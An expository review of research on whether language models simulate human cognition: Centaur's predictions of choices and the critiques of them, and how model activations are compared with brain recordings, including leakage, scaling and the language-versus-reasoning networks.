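Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur's predictions depend on the task instructions. They chose the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best, including one about which trees to plant in two gardens. They deleted the instructions in one condition and, in another, replaced them with an order to output the letter J whenever the opening brackets appeared. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the order as "Please choose option A".) A model that followed this order would have predicted J every time and fitted people's choices badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding kept only the past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks.

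They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The result from past choices alone is good evidence that such cues can account for much of its accuracy. The J test is harder to interpret, because the rest of the transcript still described each tree and how many points each choice had earned, and showed that the participant plainly wasn't always pressing J. A psychologist asked to predict that participant's next choice would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it made some use of them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the work hadn't refuted the broader programme but had shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur team did not reply to Live Science's questions before publication.

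Oh and Gobet ran a more thorough test on their smaller models. They kept the choices and the layout of the transcripts but replaced details such as the size of a reward with placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of the models' gain from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials made no difference when the trials were independent, but it did when earlier responses determined what came next.

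These results count against the claim that such models need only the history of choices. However, a sensible predictor that lacks information should do no worse than chance. The placeholders probably also confused the models, which had never seen text like this in training, so the 75.7 per cent may overstate how much they rely on the details. In addition, Oh and Gobet didn't run the test on Centaur itself.

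### Playing without a human to follow

When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input usually includes her first 49. Researchers can also run it through the experiment without her, adding its own choices to the transcript instead of hers. This is a harder test, because a rule like "repeat the last choice" may predict a person's choices well but will perform badly when used to make every choice.

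Binz and colleagues ran three tests of this kind. On a slot-machine game that measures how people explore, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. A treasure-hunt game showed more about how players choose. Players pick a spaceship that takes them to one of two planets, where they may find treasure. If a ship that usually flies to one planet lands on the other and the player finds treasure, she can choose the same ship again, or she can work out that the other ship is more likely to take her back. People differ in how much they rely on each strategy, and Centaur's simulated players did too.

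In the third test, players had to predict the moves of people or of an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy but the artificial player's with only 35 per cent. Human volunteers had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results. In one of their games, the first slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. Someone who is paying attention switches machines soon afterwards. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. Llama, which predicted individual choices less well, switched more convincingly. However, they compared these runs with choices generated by a learning formula like the one above, not with those of real players.

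Namazova and colleagues also used the same exploration game as Binz and colleagues. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur showed no such effect. This doesn't directly contradict Binz and colleagues' result, since a player can earn a human-like score without changing its choices over time as people do. On a card-sorting task that wasn't in Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people.

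### Remembering 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could produce. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news report from *Science*, describes two of their tests. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. In a test of reaction time, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond.

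Centaur could do this because nothing in its design imposes human limits. A Transformer can look back at every digit in its input, and it can write "1 millisecond" as easily as "400 milliseconds". Psych-101 does include a test of memory for digits, but participants in such tests rarely face lists much longer than they can recall, so a model trained on their choices wouldn't learn what happens at 256 digits. Centaur's behaviour may therefore be an ordinary failure to generalise, but that doesn't fit the claim that it can simulate people in any experiment expressible in words.

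These failures are better evidence about Centaur's process than a slightly worse score would be. People make errors on long lists because of how their memory works. If Centaur makes similar errors on short lists but recalls 256 digits perfectly, its errors on the short lists must have a different cause.

### Predicting choices and explaining them

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues mainly argue that a model can predict behaviour successfully without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from people. Centaur's trouble with the artificial player shows that it shares a human weakness after training on human choices, but this doesn't answer the objection, because similar training on the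 artificial player's choices might have worked just as well.

The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three things a model can do: predict what people choose, reach its predictions by the steps people use, and help us understand why people choose as they do. A model that does one may not do the others. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts slot-machine players fairly well but leaves out their reasons. A perfect copy of someone's brain would use the same steps as the original, but we might not understand it any better. The slot-machine formula explains how rewards change a person's choices, even though Centaur predicts those choices better.

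Centaur predicts people's choices well, at least in experiments like those it trained on. The evidence that it works as people do is much weaker. Its mixture of strategies in the treasure hunt is some evidence for this, but its failure to switch slot machines and its memory for digits are evidence against it.

Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. Oh and Gobet see a similar use for their models, which can estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and therefore how much a theory has left to explain.

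Binz and colleagues gave an example of how this could work. Participants chose between two products that four experts had rated good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this idea into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies from the original study, but not as well as Centaur did.

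The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

Suppose the most and least reliable of four experts like product A, and all but the most reliable like product B. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in order of reliability, A gets a reliability score of 1.125 and B gets 0.875, but B has three good ratings and A has two. Someone whose σ is 0.9 gives the reliability score a weight of 0.9 and the number of good ratings a weight of 0.1. Her totals are 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so she tends to choose A. Someone who weighs the two equally tends to choose B. The new formula fitted the data about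 as well as Centaur.

Unlike Centaur, this formula proposes a specific way in which people might decide, and psychologists can test it with new products and ratings. Its development also shows that a model can help explain human thought without thinking as people do. The researchers needed Centaur only to find the choices their earlier formula had missed, and they worked out the reason themselves.

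*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found in Centaur's simulated data can also hold for real people. The study used a variant of the same kind of product choice, in which participants got no feedback on their choices and no trial depended on the one before. It therefore avoided the long sequences of choices in which Centaur has behaved least like a person. For tasks further from Centaur's training data, the study recommends using human participants.

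## How well models predict recorded brain activity, and why

Choices and response times come at the end of a thought process, but brain recordings capture some of the process itself, as a person reads a sentence or follows a story. If a model's activations for the same text match those recordings, that might be evidence that the model goes through a similar process.

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. It covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. It tracks activity within fractions of a second, but only where the patient needed electrodes.

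### From a story to a brain score

Researchers usually compare language models with brains by fitting an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies, 22 of which used this method.

Participants listen to a story, and the researchers run its transcript through the language model, saving the activations that one layer produces for each word. They then look for weights that turn these activations into the activity at one recording site, such as a voxel or an electrode. A common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

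Σₜ (yₜ − xₜ · w)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yₜ is the activity at the site for word *t*, and xₜ is the list of activations for that word. The prediction, xₜ · w, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The first part of the sum measures how far the predictions are from the recorded activity. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A large model may represent each word with 8,192 numbers, while a half-hour story has only about 5,000 words. With more weights than words, a regression without the penalty could fit the recording perfectly, including its noise, and then fail on new text.

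The researchers therefore use only part of the recording for fitting and test the predictions on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. They repeat this for every site and often for every layer.

Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the activity is predictable, called the noise ceiling. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, use a common method, which is to predict one participant's brain activity from another's. If that gives a correlation of 0.4 and the language model's predictions give 0.3, the model has reached 75 per cent of the ceiling. Reporting results as a percentage of the ceiling can make weak predictions look strong. At a site where the ceiling is 0.05, a correlation of 0.04 counts as 80 per cent.

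This procedure fits only the regression to the brain recordings and leaves the language model's settings unchanged. A high brain score shows that the model's activations contain information that also affects the recording. Like a successful probe, the score doesn't show what the model uses that information for.

### Layers and milliseconds

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared dozens of language models and reported that the best Transformers predicted nearly all of the predictable activity in some recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better, which suggested that brains might process language by predicting it too. But some Transformers predicted brain activity surprisingly well before training, when their settings were still random.

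In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and seven of them had electrodes in the areas the researchers wanted to study. For each electrode, the researchers fitted 7,728 encoding models, one for each combination of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 161 delays, which ranged from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after.

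In Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe long associated with language, early layers predicted activity best around the start of a word and later layers slightly afterwards. The correlation between a layer's number and the delay at which it predicted best was 0.85. In the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, the first layer did best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. A peak before the word could reflect anticipation or traces of earlier words, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The researchers found no such sequence in an area close to the early auditory cortex. Llama 2 gave similar results.

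This is more informative than a high brain score alone, because the order of intermediate results can distinguish procedures that share those results. For example, repeated addition and the column method both produce 141 and 282 when used to multiply 47 by 36, but repeated addition produces 141 first, while the column method produces 282 first.

The sequence might arise simply because early layers mostly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with a blend of the two in between. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by making 10,000 sets of artificial layers, each layer a simple mixture of GPT-2 XL's first and last. The real layers matched the order of brain activity significantly better. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the 48 layers aren't 48 independent observations, but the relationship also held in an analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes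 and between patients.

The researchers also tried features from traditional linguistics, describing each word by its sounds, its meaningful parts, its grammatical role and its meaning. These features predicted brain activity less well than the language models did, and they didn't reproduce the sequence. But the grammatical description was fairly crude, listing the parts of speech of the word and of a few words connected to it in the sentence. Goldstein and colleagues accept that another version of the traditional approach might do better, perhaps even better than language models.

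It's also unclear what steps make up the sequence. Any system that starts with a word and gradually computes its meaning in context might show a similar order, whatever steps it uses. A layer's job can vary with the input, so researchers can't simply label layer 10 "grammar" and layer 30 "meaning" and look for the same two stages in Broca's area. The structure differs too, because GPT-2 XL passes a word through 48 separate layers, while the brain's sequence unfolded over time within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, which applies the same computation repeatedly, may be a closer match to the brain.

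### Bigger models

If language models predict brain activity because they capture something important about language, better models should predict it better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing how well models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) predicted brain activity in ten epilepsy patients listening to a half-hour podcast. Each tenfold increase in size improved predictions by roughly the same amount, until the gains levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Predictions also improved with size within GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain the whole trend.

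Larger models also give the regression more numbers to predict from. The smallest model described each word with 768 numbers and the largest with 8,192. When Hong and colleagues compressed every model's list of numbers to the same length, larger models still did better, though all the predictions were considerably worse. But López-Cardona and colleagues describe an fMRI study by Lin and others in which the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same design and size. It is still uncertain how much of the benefit of size comes from what larger models learn.

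These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that larger models predict reading times worse when the predictions come from their last layer. Hong and colleagues used the layer that worked best for each electrode, usually an intermediate one. In their largest GPT-Neo model, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter of the network.

Post-training may also affect predictions of brain activity and behaviour differently. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports that models fit fMRI recordings better after they were trained to follow instructions. In the research that López-Cardona and colleagues review, one comparison of 25 models found an average improvement of 6 per cent, while another found no significant benefit after accounting for model size. If the improvement is real, it contrasts with the tests by Centaur's developers, in which ordinary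 post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people's choices.

### How neighbouring scans leak

A model can get a high brain score without capturing anything about language if the researchers divide the recording carelessly. Suppose a scanner takes a scan every two seconds. The blood response to a word peaks about six seconds later, so activity rises and falls slowly and neighbouring scans look alike. One voxel might give these readings:

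| Time in seconds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Now suppose the researchers randomly pick the scans at 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds for testing. Someone who had never heard the story could predict each one by averaging the scans on either side, which are in the training data. The predictions would be 4, 6, 4 and 2. The real readings are 5, 7, 3 and 1, so the correlation between the two sets is 0.95.

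A regression can do much the same thing with a language model's activations. Neighbouring words have nearly the same preceding text, so their activations tend to be similar, and the regression can learn that a particular stretch of the story goes with high readings. The usual way of allowing for the slow blood response makes this worse. Merlin and Toneva, for instance, predict each scan from the words read during that scan and the previous five scans, so two successive scans share five-sixths of their input.

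The remedy is to test on a continuous stretch of the recording. If the test set is everything from 12 seconds on, the nearest training reading is the 6 at 10 seconds, and predicting 6 for all four test readings captures none of their ups and downs. Merlin and Toneva hold out a quarter of the text at a time, so only readings at the edges of the test set have close neighbours in the training set.

Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed that this problem mattered in practice by reanalysing recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, mainly fMRI scans of people reading short passages. With shuffled test data, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did. With continuous test data, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage explained what untrained models could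 predict. For trained models, those two features explained most of the score when combined with fixed word vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. This left little for context and sentence structure to explain.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that, if these findings are correct, current brain scores don't show that models and brains share a mechanism. It adds that neuroscientists could check whether a vision network's layers matched an already known sequence of visual areas in the brain, but they don't understand the stages of language processing well enough to say what a successful match would look like.

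Leakage between training and test data can't explain every result. Hong and colleagues split the podcast they used into continuous stretches, and even the smallest GPT-Neo model predicted brain activity better than its untrained counterpart, fixed word vectors or features of the speech sounds did. This doesn't show that the trained model's advantage comes from grammar, because context also helps a model tell which sense of a word is meant, such as whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river.

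In 2023, Carina Kauf and colleagues investigated why models predict brain activity by giving GPT-2 XL altered versions of the sentences people had read in the scanner. Scrambling the word order reduced the brain score only modestly. Removing or replacing the words that carried most of the meaning reduced it much more. This suggests that most of the match came from what the sentences were about rather than how the words fitted together.

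People can often guess how words fit together without knowing their order. For example, "dog", "chased" and "ball" are enough to tell you that the dog did the chasing. A brain score based on ordinary sentences may therefore barely depend on whether a model handles sentence structure as people do. But the remaining match isn't necessarily trivial. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for success at predicting the next word, and still found a match in language areas.

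### Controls that may be too strict

Jia (2026) argues in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* that a good prediction score should be only the first of several requirements. A model's activations would also have to predict better than a set of controls, including the same activations shifted to the wrong point in the story and random numbers that drift as slowly as brain activity. The pattern of the model's predictions across recording sites would have to resemble the pattern in real brains. Removing information about one aspect of language, such as the boundaries between phrases, would have to worsen the predictions that should depend on it more than it worsens others. Finally, the model's score would have to come close enough to the score achieved by using one set of brain recordings to predict another.

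Jia applied these tests to three sets of recordings and reached 146 overall verdicts, none of them positive. The controls accounted for every apparent match between a model and a brain.

Jia checked that this test could find a match where there was one by planting an artificial signal, which the test detected. In one dataset, brain activity from one session also passed the test of patterns across sites when he compared it with activity from another session. But when he compared different people listening to a podcast, their brain activity did not pass that test, so a language model could hardly be expected to pass it either.

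The study is a preprint by a single author, and its models were small, ranging from a cut-down GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. Of the 146 verdicts, 134 came from one dataset. More seriously, the raw correlation between predicted and real activity was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons that tested prediction. Other researchers regularly find positive correlations, so Jia's analysis may have been poor at detecting what language models can predict. He also accepts that strict controls can remove real effects of language. For example, slow changes in brain activity may partly reflect changes in the story's subject. His results justify asking for better controls, but they are weak evidence that models and brains have nothing in common.

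### When the director brings the cameraman

To test whether models represent sentence structure as brains do, researchers need sentences whose structure can't be inferred from the words alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 of them for *When word order matters*, in six groups of 18. One group began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some sentences in a group added details such as a time or place, which changed the meaning only a little. Others swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

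Fodor and colleagues compared models with brains by representational similarity analysis. This method doesn't fit a regression. Researchers measure how similar the brain's responses are for every pair of sentences, measure how similar the model's representations are for the same pairs, and correlate the two tables. Here is an invented example:

| Pair of sentences | Brain | Words only | Words sorted by role |
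|---|---|---|---|
| Original and swapped | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Original and detailed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Swapped and detailed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The original and swapped sentences contain the same words, so a model based only on words represents them identically. In this example, brain activity for the original is more similar to that for the version with extra details than to that for the swapped sentence. A model that records who brought what to whom ranks the three sentence pairs in the same order as the brain data, although its similarity scores differ.

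Thirty people read each sentence four times in a scanner. The researchers compared four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averaged fixed word vectors and ignored word order. The second used Transformers. The third sorted the words into roles, such as who acts and what is acted on, and averaged the word vectors within each role. The fourth used a graph of how the parts of the sentence were related. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table shows the correlations for sentence pairs from the same group, using brain activity from language areas.

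| Representation | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph of the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |

The negative correlations are partly due to the study's design. Within each group, pairs with nearly the same words often had very different meanings, so a model that relied on words would tend to rank the pairs backwards. Transformers did better than the average of word vectors but worse than both methods that explicitly represent the sentence's structure. Fodor and colleagues had predicted the order of the first three.

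The Transformer figures average five systems: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBART, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. None of these is a current chatbot. The researchers also tested Llama 3 layer by layer, and only two early layers had slightly positive correlations with the brain for these pairs.

Despite these results, Transformers may capture who did what to whom. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. They also used GPT-4 to sort the words into roles for their most successful method. Fodor and colleagues conclude that Transformers can represent sentence structure but don't combine it with word meaning in the way brains do.

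That conclusion depends on the method of comparison. An encoding model can give a large weight to the few activations that matter and little or none to the rest, which makes it easy for a language model to match the brain. Representational similarity analysis, as Fodor and colleagues used it, counts all the activations. If a language model represents roles in only a small part of its activations, the roles will barely affect its table of similarities. The model can therefore get a high brain score from an encoding model and still do badly in Fodor and colleagues' test.

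In the published reviews of *When word order matters*, one referee noted that a Transformer did best when the comparison included all pairs of sentences, not just those from the same group. Fodor and colleagues replied that this advantage disappeared when they controlled for how similarly the visual cortex responded to the sentences. The referee also noted that the two structured methods matched the visual cortex especially well, which is awkward for a theory about meaning. Another concern was that using a different similarity measure on the same sentence graphs turned a positive correlation with the brain into a negative one.

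Across sentence pairs from the same group, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity, less than either structured method had. Fodor and colleagues suggest that rating pairs of sentences is a different task from reading them one at a time. That's plausible, but it is hard to be confident that the scans measured meaning if people's own judgements of meaning don't match them. The best correlation with the brain was only 0.07. The experiment makes a good case that a high brain score on ordinary text can hide differences in how models and people represent sentences, but it's too early to say which representation the brain uses.

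### Making a model worse at predicting the brain

The studies described so far compare existing models without altering them. Models that predict brain activity well also tend to be good at language, but both could result from more training or a larger network. Merlin and Toneva tried to test whether the two are linked more directly by changing how well a model predicts brain activity and seeing what else changed.

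The researchers used three small models: BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They had fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. They attached a component to each model that learned to predict these recordings from the model's activations, then trained the model to make those predictions fail. At the same time, they kept training the model to predict missing or next words, so that it wouldn't lose its ability to process language.

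This kind of training could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. To control for this, Merlin and Toneva put other copies through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order, so that they didn't match the words. They compared two copies, one trained each way, only if both predicted text about equally well and the one trained on correctly matched scans had become significantly worse at predicting brain activity.

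Merlin and Toneva then used more than 200 datasets to test what probes could read from the models' activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contained a negation. Overall, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2, where it just missed statistical significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other. When they did the opposite and trained models to predict the scans better, those models beat the copies trained on misordered scans in every setting but didn't always beat the original model.

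Unlike a correlation, the intervention rules out size and general quality as explanations for the difference between the copies, because they all began as the same model and went through nearly the same training. Some of the information that makes a model's activations predict brain activity must therefore also be information about language.

Merlin and Toneva go further, concluding that a match with the brain is important for competence in language. But their procedure removes information from the model, which doesn't show whether the model and the brain arrived at that information in the same way. Suppose a voxel responds more to verbs than to nouns. To make that voxel unpredictable from the model, the procedure has to remove information about which words are verbs, and a probe for parts of speech will then do worse. This would happen even if the brain and the model recognised verbs by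 completely different methods.

The models also predicted text about as well as before, which suggests that they made little use of the lost information for that task or still had it in a form the probes couldn't detect. Changing the 141 to 151 in the multiplication example was a more informative test, because the two methods would then give different answers. A comparable experiment on language would change one step inside a model and check whether its mistakes resembled those people make when the corresponding step goes wrong in the brain.

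## Whether models resemble the brain's language areas or its thinking areas

Most studies that compare models with brain recordings use recordings from areas that process language. But the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that people do much of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain, so a model could match the language areas without sharing that reasoning.

### Thinking without the language network

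Researchers find a person's language areas by scanning her brain while she reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond much more strongly to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, form her language network. This network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is also active when she speaks or writes. It therefore seems to hold her knowledge of words and grammar rather than of sounds or letters.

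The language network doesn't respond in this way to arithmetic or other thinking tasks that involve no language, as Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). Mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems activate different areas, called the multiple demand network. Working out what other people believe, such as where Anna thinks her keys are, activates the theory of mind network.

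Brain damage can show whether a task depends on a brain area, which a scan can't. People with severe aphasia, often after a stroke, lose much of their vocabulary and grammar. If multiplying 47 by 36 required the language network, they should be unable to do it. Yet Fedorenko and colleagues cite many patients who could still solve mathematical problems, reason about logic and causes, understand what someone else believed, or find their way around. The researchers who studied these patients had tested their language carefully to make sure the problem wasn't just with speaking or hearing.

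These patients had learned to speak before they fell ill, so language may have helped them learn to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their conclusion to mature brains and call the evidence about children complex and controversial. Someone who can reason without language might still reason faster or more accurately with it.

### What language is for

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication. The design of languages also supports this, because many of their features help listeners understand a message despite noise or distraction. In "The keys are here", for example, both the noun and the verb show that there is more than one key, so a listener who misses the "s" can still tell from "are". Fedorenko argues in Medical Xpress (2024) that such features would be irrelevant if language were mainly for private thought.

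Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language, like art, isn't *for* anything. In his view, it creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the patients who reason well after losing most of their language, unless the thoughts that language creates are of a special kind. Other critics have argued that language is widely distributed across the brain, and Fedorenko's group has published a reply. If these critics are right, a task might involve language even when the language network shows little activity.

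Where reasoning happens matters more for comparing models with people than what language is for. If people reason largely outside the language network, text may contain the results of their thinking without the steps. Suppose a shopkeeper works out how many nails are in 36 boxes of 47 and writes "1,692 nails" on an order form. A model trained on the form has to predict the number, but the form doesn't show how she got it. Other texts include worked solutions, but if the steps in her head weren't in words, a written solution is at best a translation of them.

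This weakens the argument that a model must learn human thought processes to predict human text, but it doesn't show that models can't reason. A Transformer has no separate network for language, and training it to predict results like the shopkeeper's favors developing some way of calculating them.

### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied the separation of language and thought to models in 2024. They distinguished *formal competence* (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from *functional competence* (the ability to use language to understand and act in the world). Continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" takes formal competence, while recognizing that the keys are no help if the cabinet has no lock takes functional competence.

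Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were good at the formal part but unreliable at the functional part. The second judgement has held up less well than the first. In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) gave ten models 70 logic problems that people had solved in a brain scanner. Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023, got 50 right. The much larger Llama 3.3 got 68, even though it had to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any steps. The people averaged about 60, but there were only ten of them and they had six seconds to respond.

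However, these results don't show that predicting text was enough. Mahowald and colleagues had suggested that models might need extra components or training signals to reason well, and developers have since made heavy use of training that rewards correct answers. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models still fail on some simple problems unlike those in their training. The distinction doesn't depend on models reasoning badly, since a model could excel at both kinds of task and still have learned them at different times or in different ways.

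### What a model learns first

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this by following eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training. They examined each model at 34 points, from before training to about 300 billion tokens. At each point, they measured how well a regression on the model's activations predicted five sets of recordings of the language network, testing it on stories or topics it had not seen.

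They measured formal competence with tests of grammar, many of which compare the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. They measured functional competence with questions about science, physical objects, social situations and common sense. They left the three smallest models out of this comparison because those models did no better than chance on many of the functional tests.

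For about the first 128 million tokens, the models predicted brain activity about as well as they had before training. The match then improved sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level for the remaining 97 per cent of training. Formal competence also levelled off early, while functional competence kept growing. Across all of training, the match with the brain followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence.

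AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language rather than knowledge of the world. That fits Fedorenko's account, but the curves can't establish it, because anything a model learns quickly and then stops improving at would follow the match about as closely. The ordinary meanings of common words may be one such thing, and the study didn't test them separately. Kauf's results with altered sentences had also suggested that the match depends more on word meanings than on word order, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasises grammar.

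Even untrained models reached about half the brain score of trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced this to the way a Transformer combines each word with those before it. Networks that used only the last word did worse, while averaging the words so far helped. A brain score can therefore partly reflect that the model and the brain both accumulate context, as almost any system for reading sentences would.

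When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units (individual numbers in a layer's list of activations) from each Pythia model, the larger models did not match the brain better. From 1 billion parameters upwards, the match got slightly worse. Hong and colleagues had found that larger models matched the brain better even after compressing the models' activations to the same length, so the effect of size seems to depend on how researchers choose what to compare.

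Reading times also suggested that models outgrow people as they train. Up to about 2 billion training tokens, models matched the brain and the reading times of 180 people more closely as they got better at predicting text. Those relationships then faded. In larger models, the match with reading times eventually tended to fall as the match with the brain rose.

None of this shows whether models' growing functional competence resembles human reasoning. The recordings came from people reading or listening to ordinary text, which doesn't reliably activate the multiple demand or theory of mind networks. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect a model's match with the multiple demand network to follow its functional competence, but had no suitable recordings to test this. AlKhamissi told Foom, an online magazine, that models' similarity to the brain was probably still improving, but that researchers weren't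 completely sure.

### Switching off language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose which units to compare with the brain by adapting a method neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model sentences and lists of made-up words, then picked the units whose activations differed most between the two.

In an earlier paper from 2025, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and other colleagues tested what such units do. Setting the selected units to zero made the models much worse at language tasks, while doing the same to randomly chosen units did far less damage. The models therefore rely on these units for language, much as people rely on the language network.

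People can lose language and keep their ability to reason, but it is difficult to test whether a text-only model can do the same. A patient with aphasia can solve a sum written in digits or arrange pictures in order, whereas a model without its language units may fail a logic problem because it can no longer process the question. A fairer test would be to switch off units that respond to reasoning and check whether the model still produces fluent text. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialised in reasoning or social understanding and found them in some models, but not consistently.

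### Logic problems in the scanner

Xiao and colleagues compared models with the brain areas that people use for deduction. They used existing scans of ten adults solving two types of problem. Made-up words kept general knowledge from helping:

- All blons are pink. All pink things are young. Ken is a blon. Therefore Ken is pink.
- Ned is slower than Max. Max is slower than Sam. Sam is slower than Rob. Therefore Sam is slower than Ned.

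The ten models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Across all the problems, their activations predicted activity in reasoning areas at 76 per cent of the noise ceiling, better than they predicted activity in the language network. But when Xiao and colleagues analysed each type of problem separately, the figure fell to about 27 per cent. Because the ceilings were low, those percentages correspond to correlations of only about 0.20 and 0.08.

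The fall matters because much of the first score may come from telling the two types of problem apart. If a voxel is more active for every problem about blons than for every problem about who is slower, a model could predict its activity fairly well just by distinguishing "all" from "slower than", without representing how anyone solves either type. The remaining 27 per cent is harder to dismiss, since untrained models did significantly worse. The models also matched reasoning areas significantly better than language areas for the problems about blons, but Xiao and colleagues report no such difference for the problems about who is slower.

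*Far from the Shallow* argues that ordinary model activations predict brain activity mainly through superficial features of language. The study separated those features from a component meant to capture reasoning and found that this component predicted activity beyond the usual language areas. It predicted activity best about 350 to 400 milliseconds after the word, later than for vocabulary, grammar or meaning. This result is more specific than a high overall score, but a late signal outside the language areas could come from many kinds of thought.

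Xiao and colleagues also used the scans to change the models. They calculated how to shift a model's activations so that the brain activity predicted from them would look more like that of a person who had answered correctly. In six models, these shifts could correct every wrong answer. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only two possible answers and the procedure stopped as soon as the model gave the right one. Still, shifts based on real scans worked better than equally large shifts based on random signals.

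In a separate test, the researchers trained all ten models on correct answers, with and without the brain scans. Adding the scans raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on a different type of logic, where Mistral-7B's best accuracy in five runs rose from 70.5 to 83.7 per cent.

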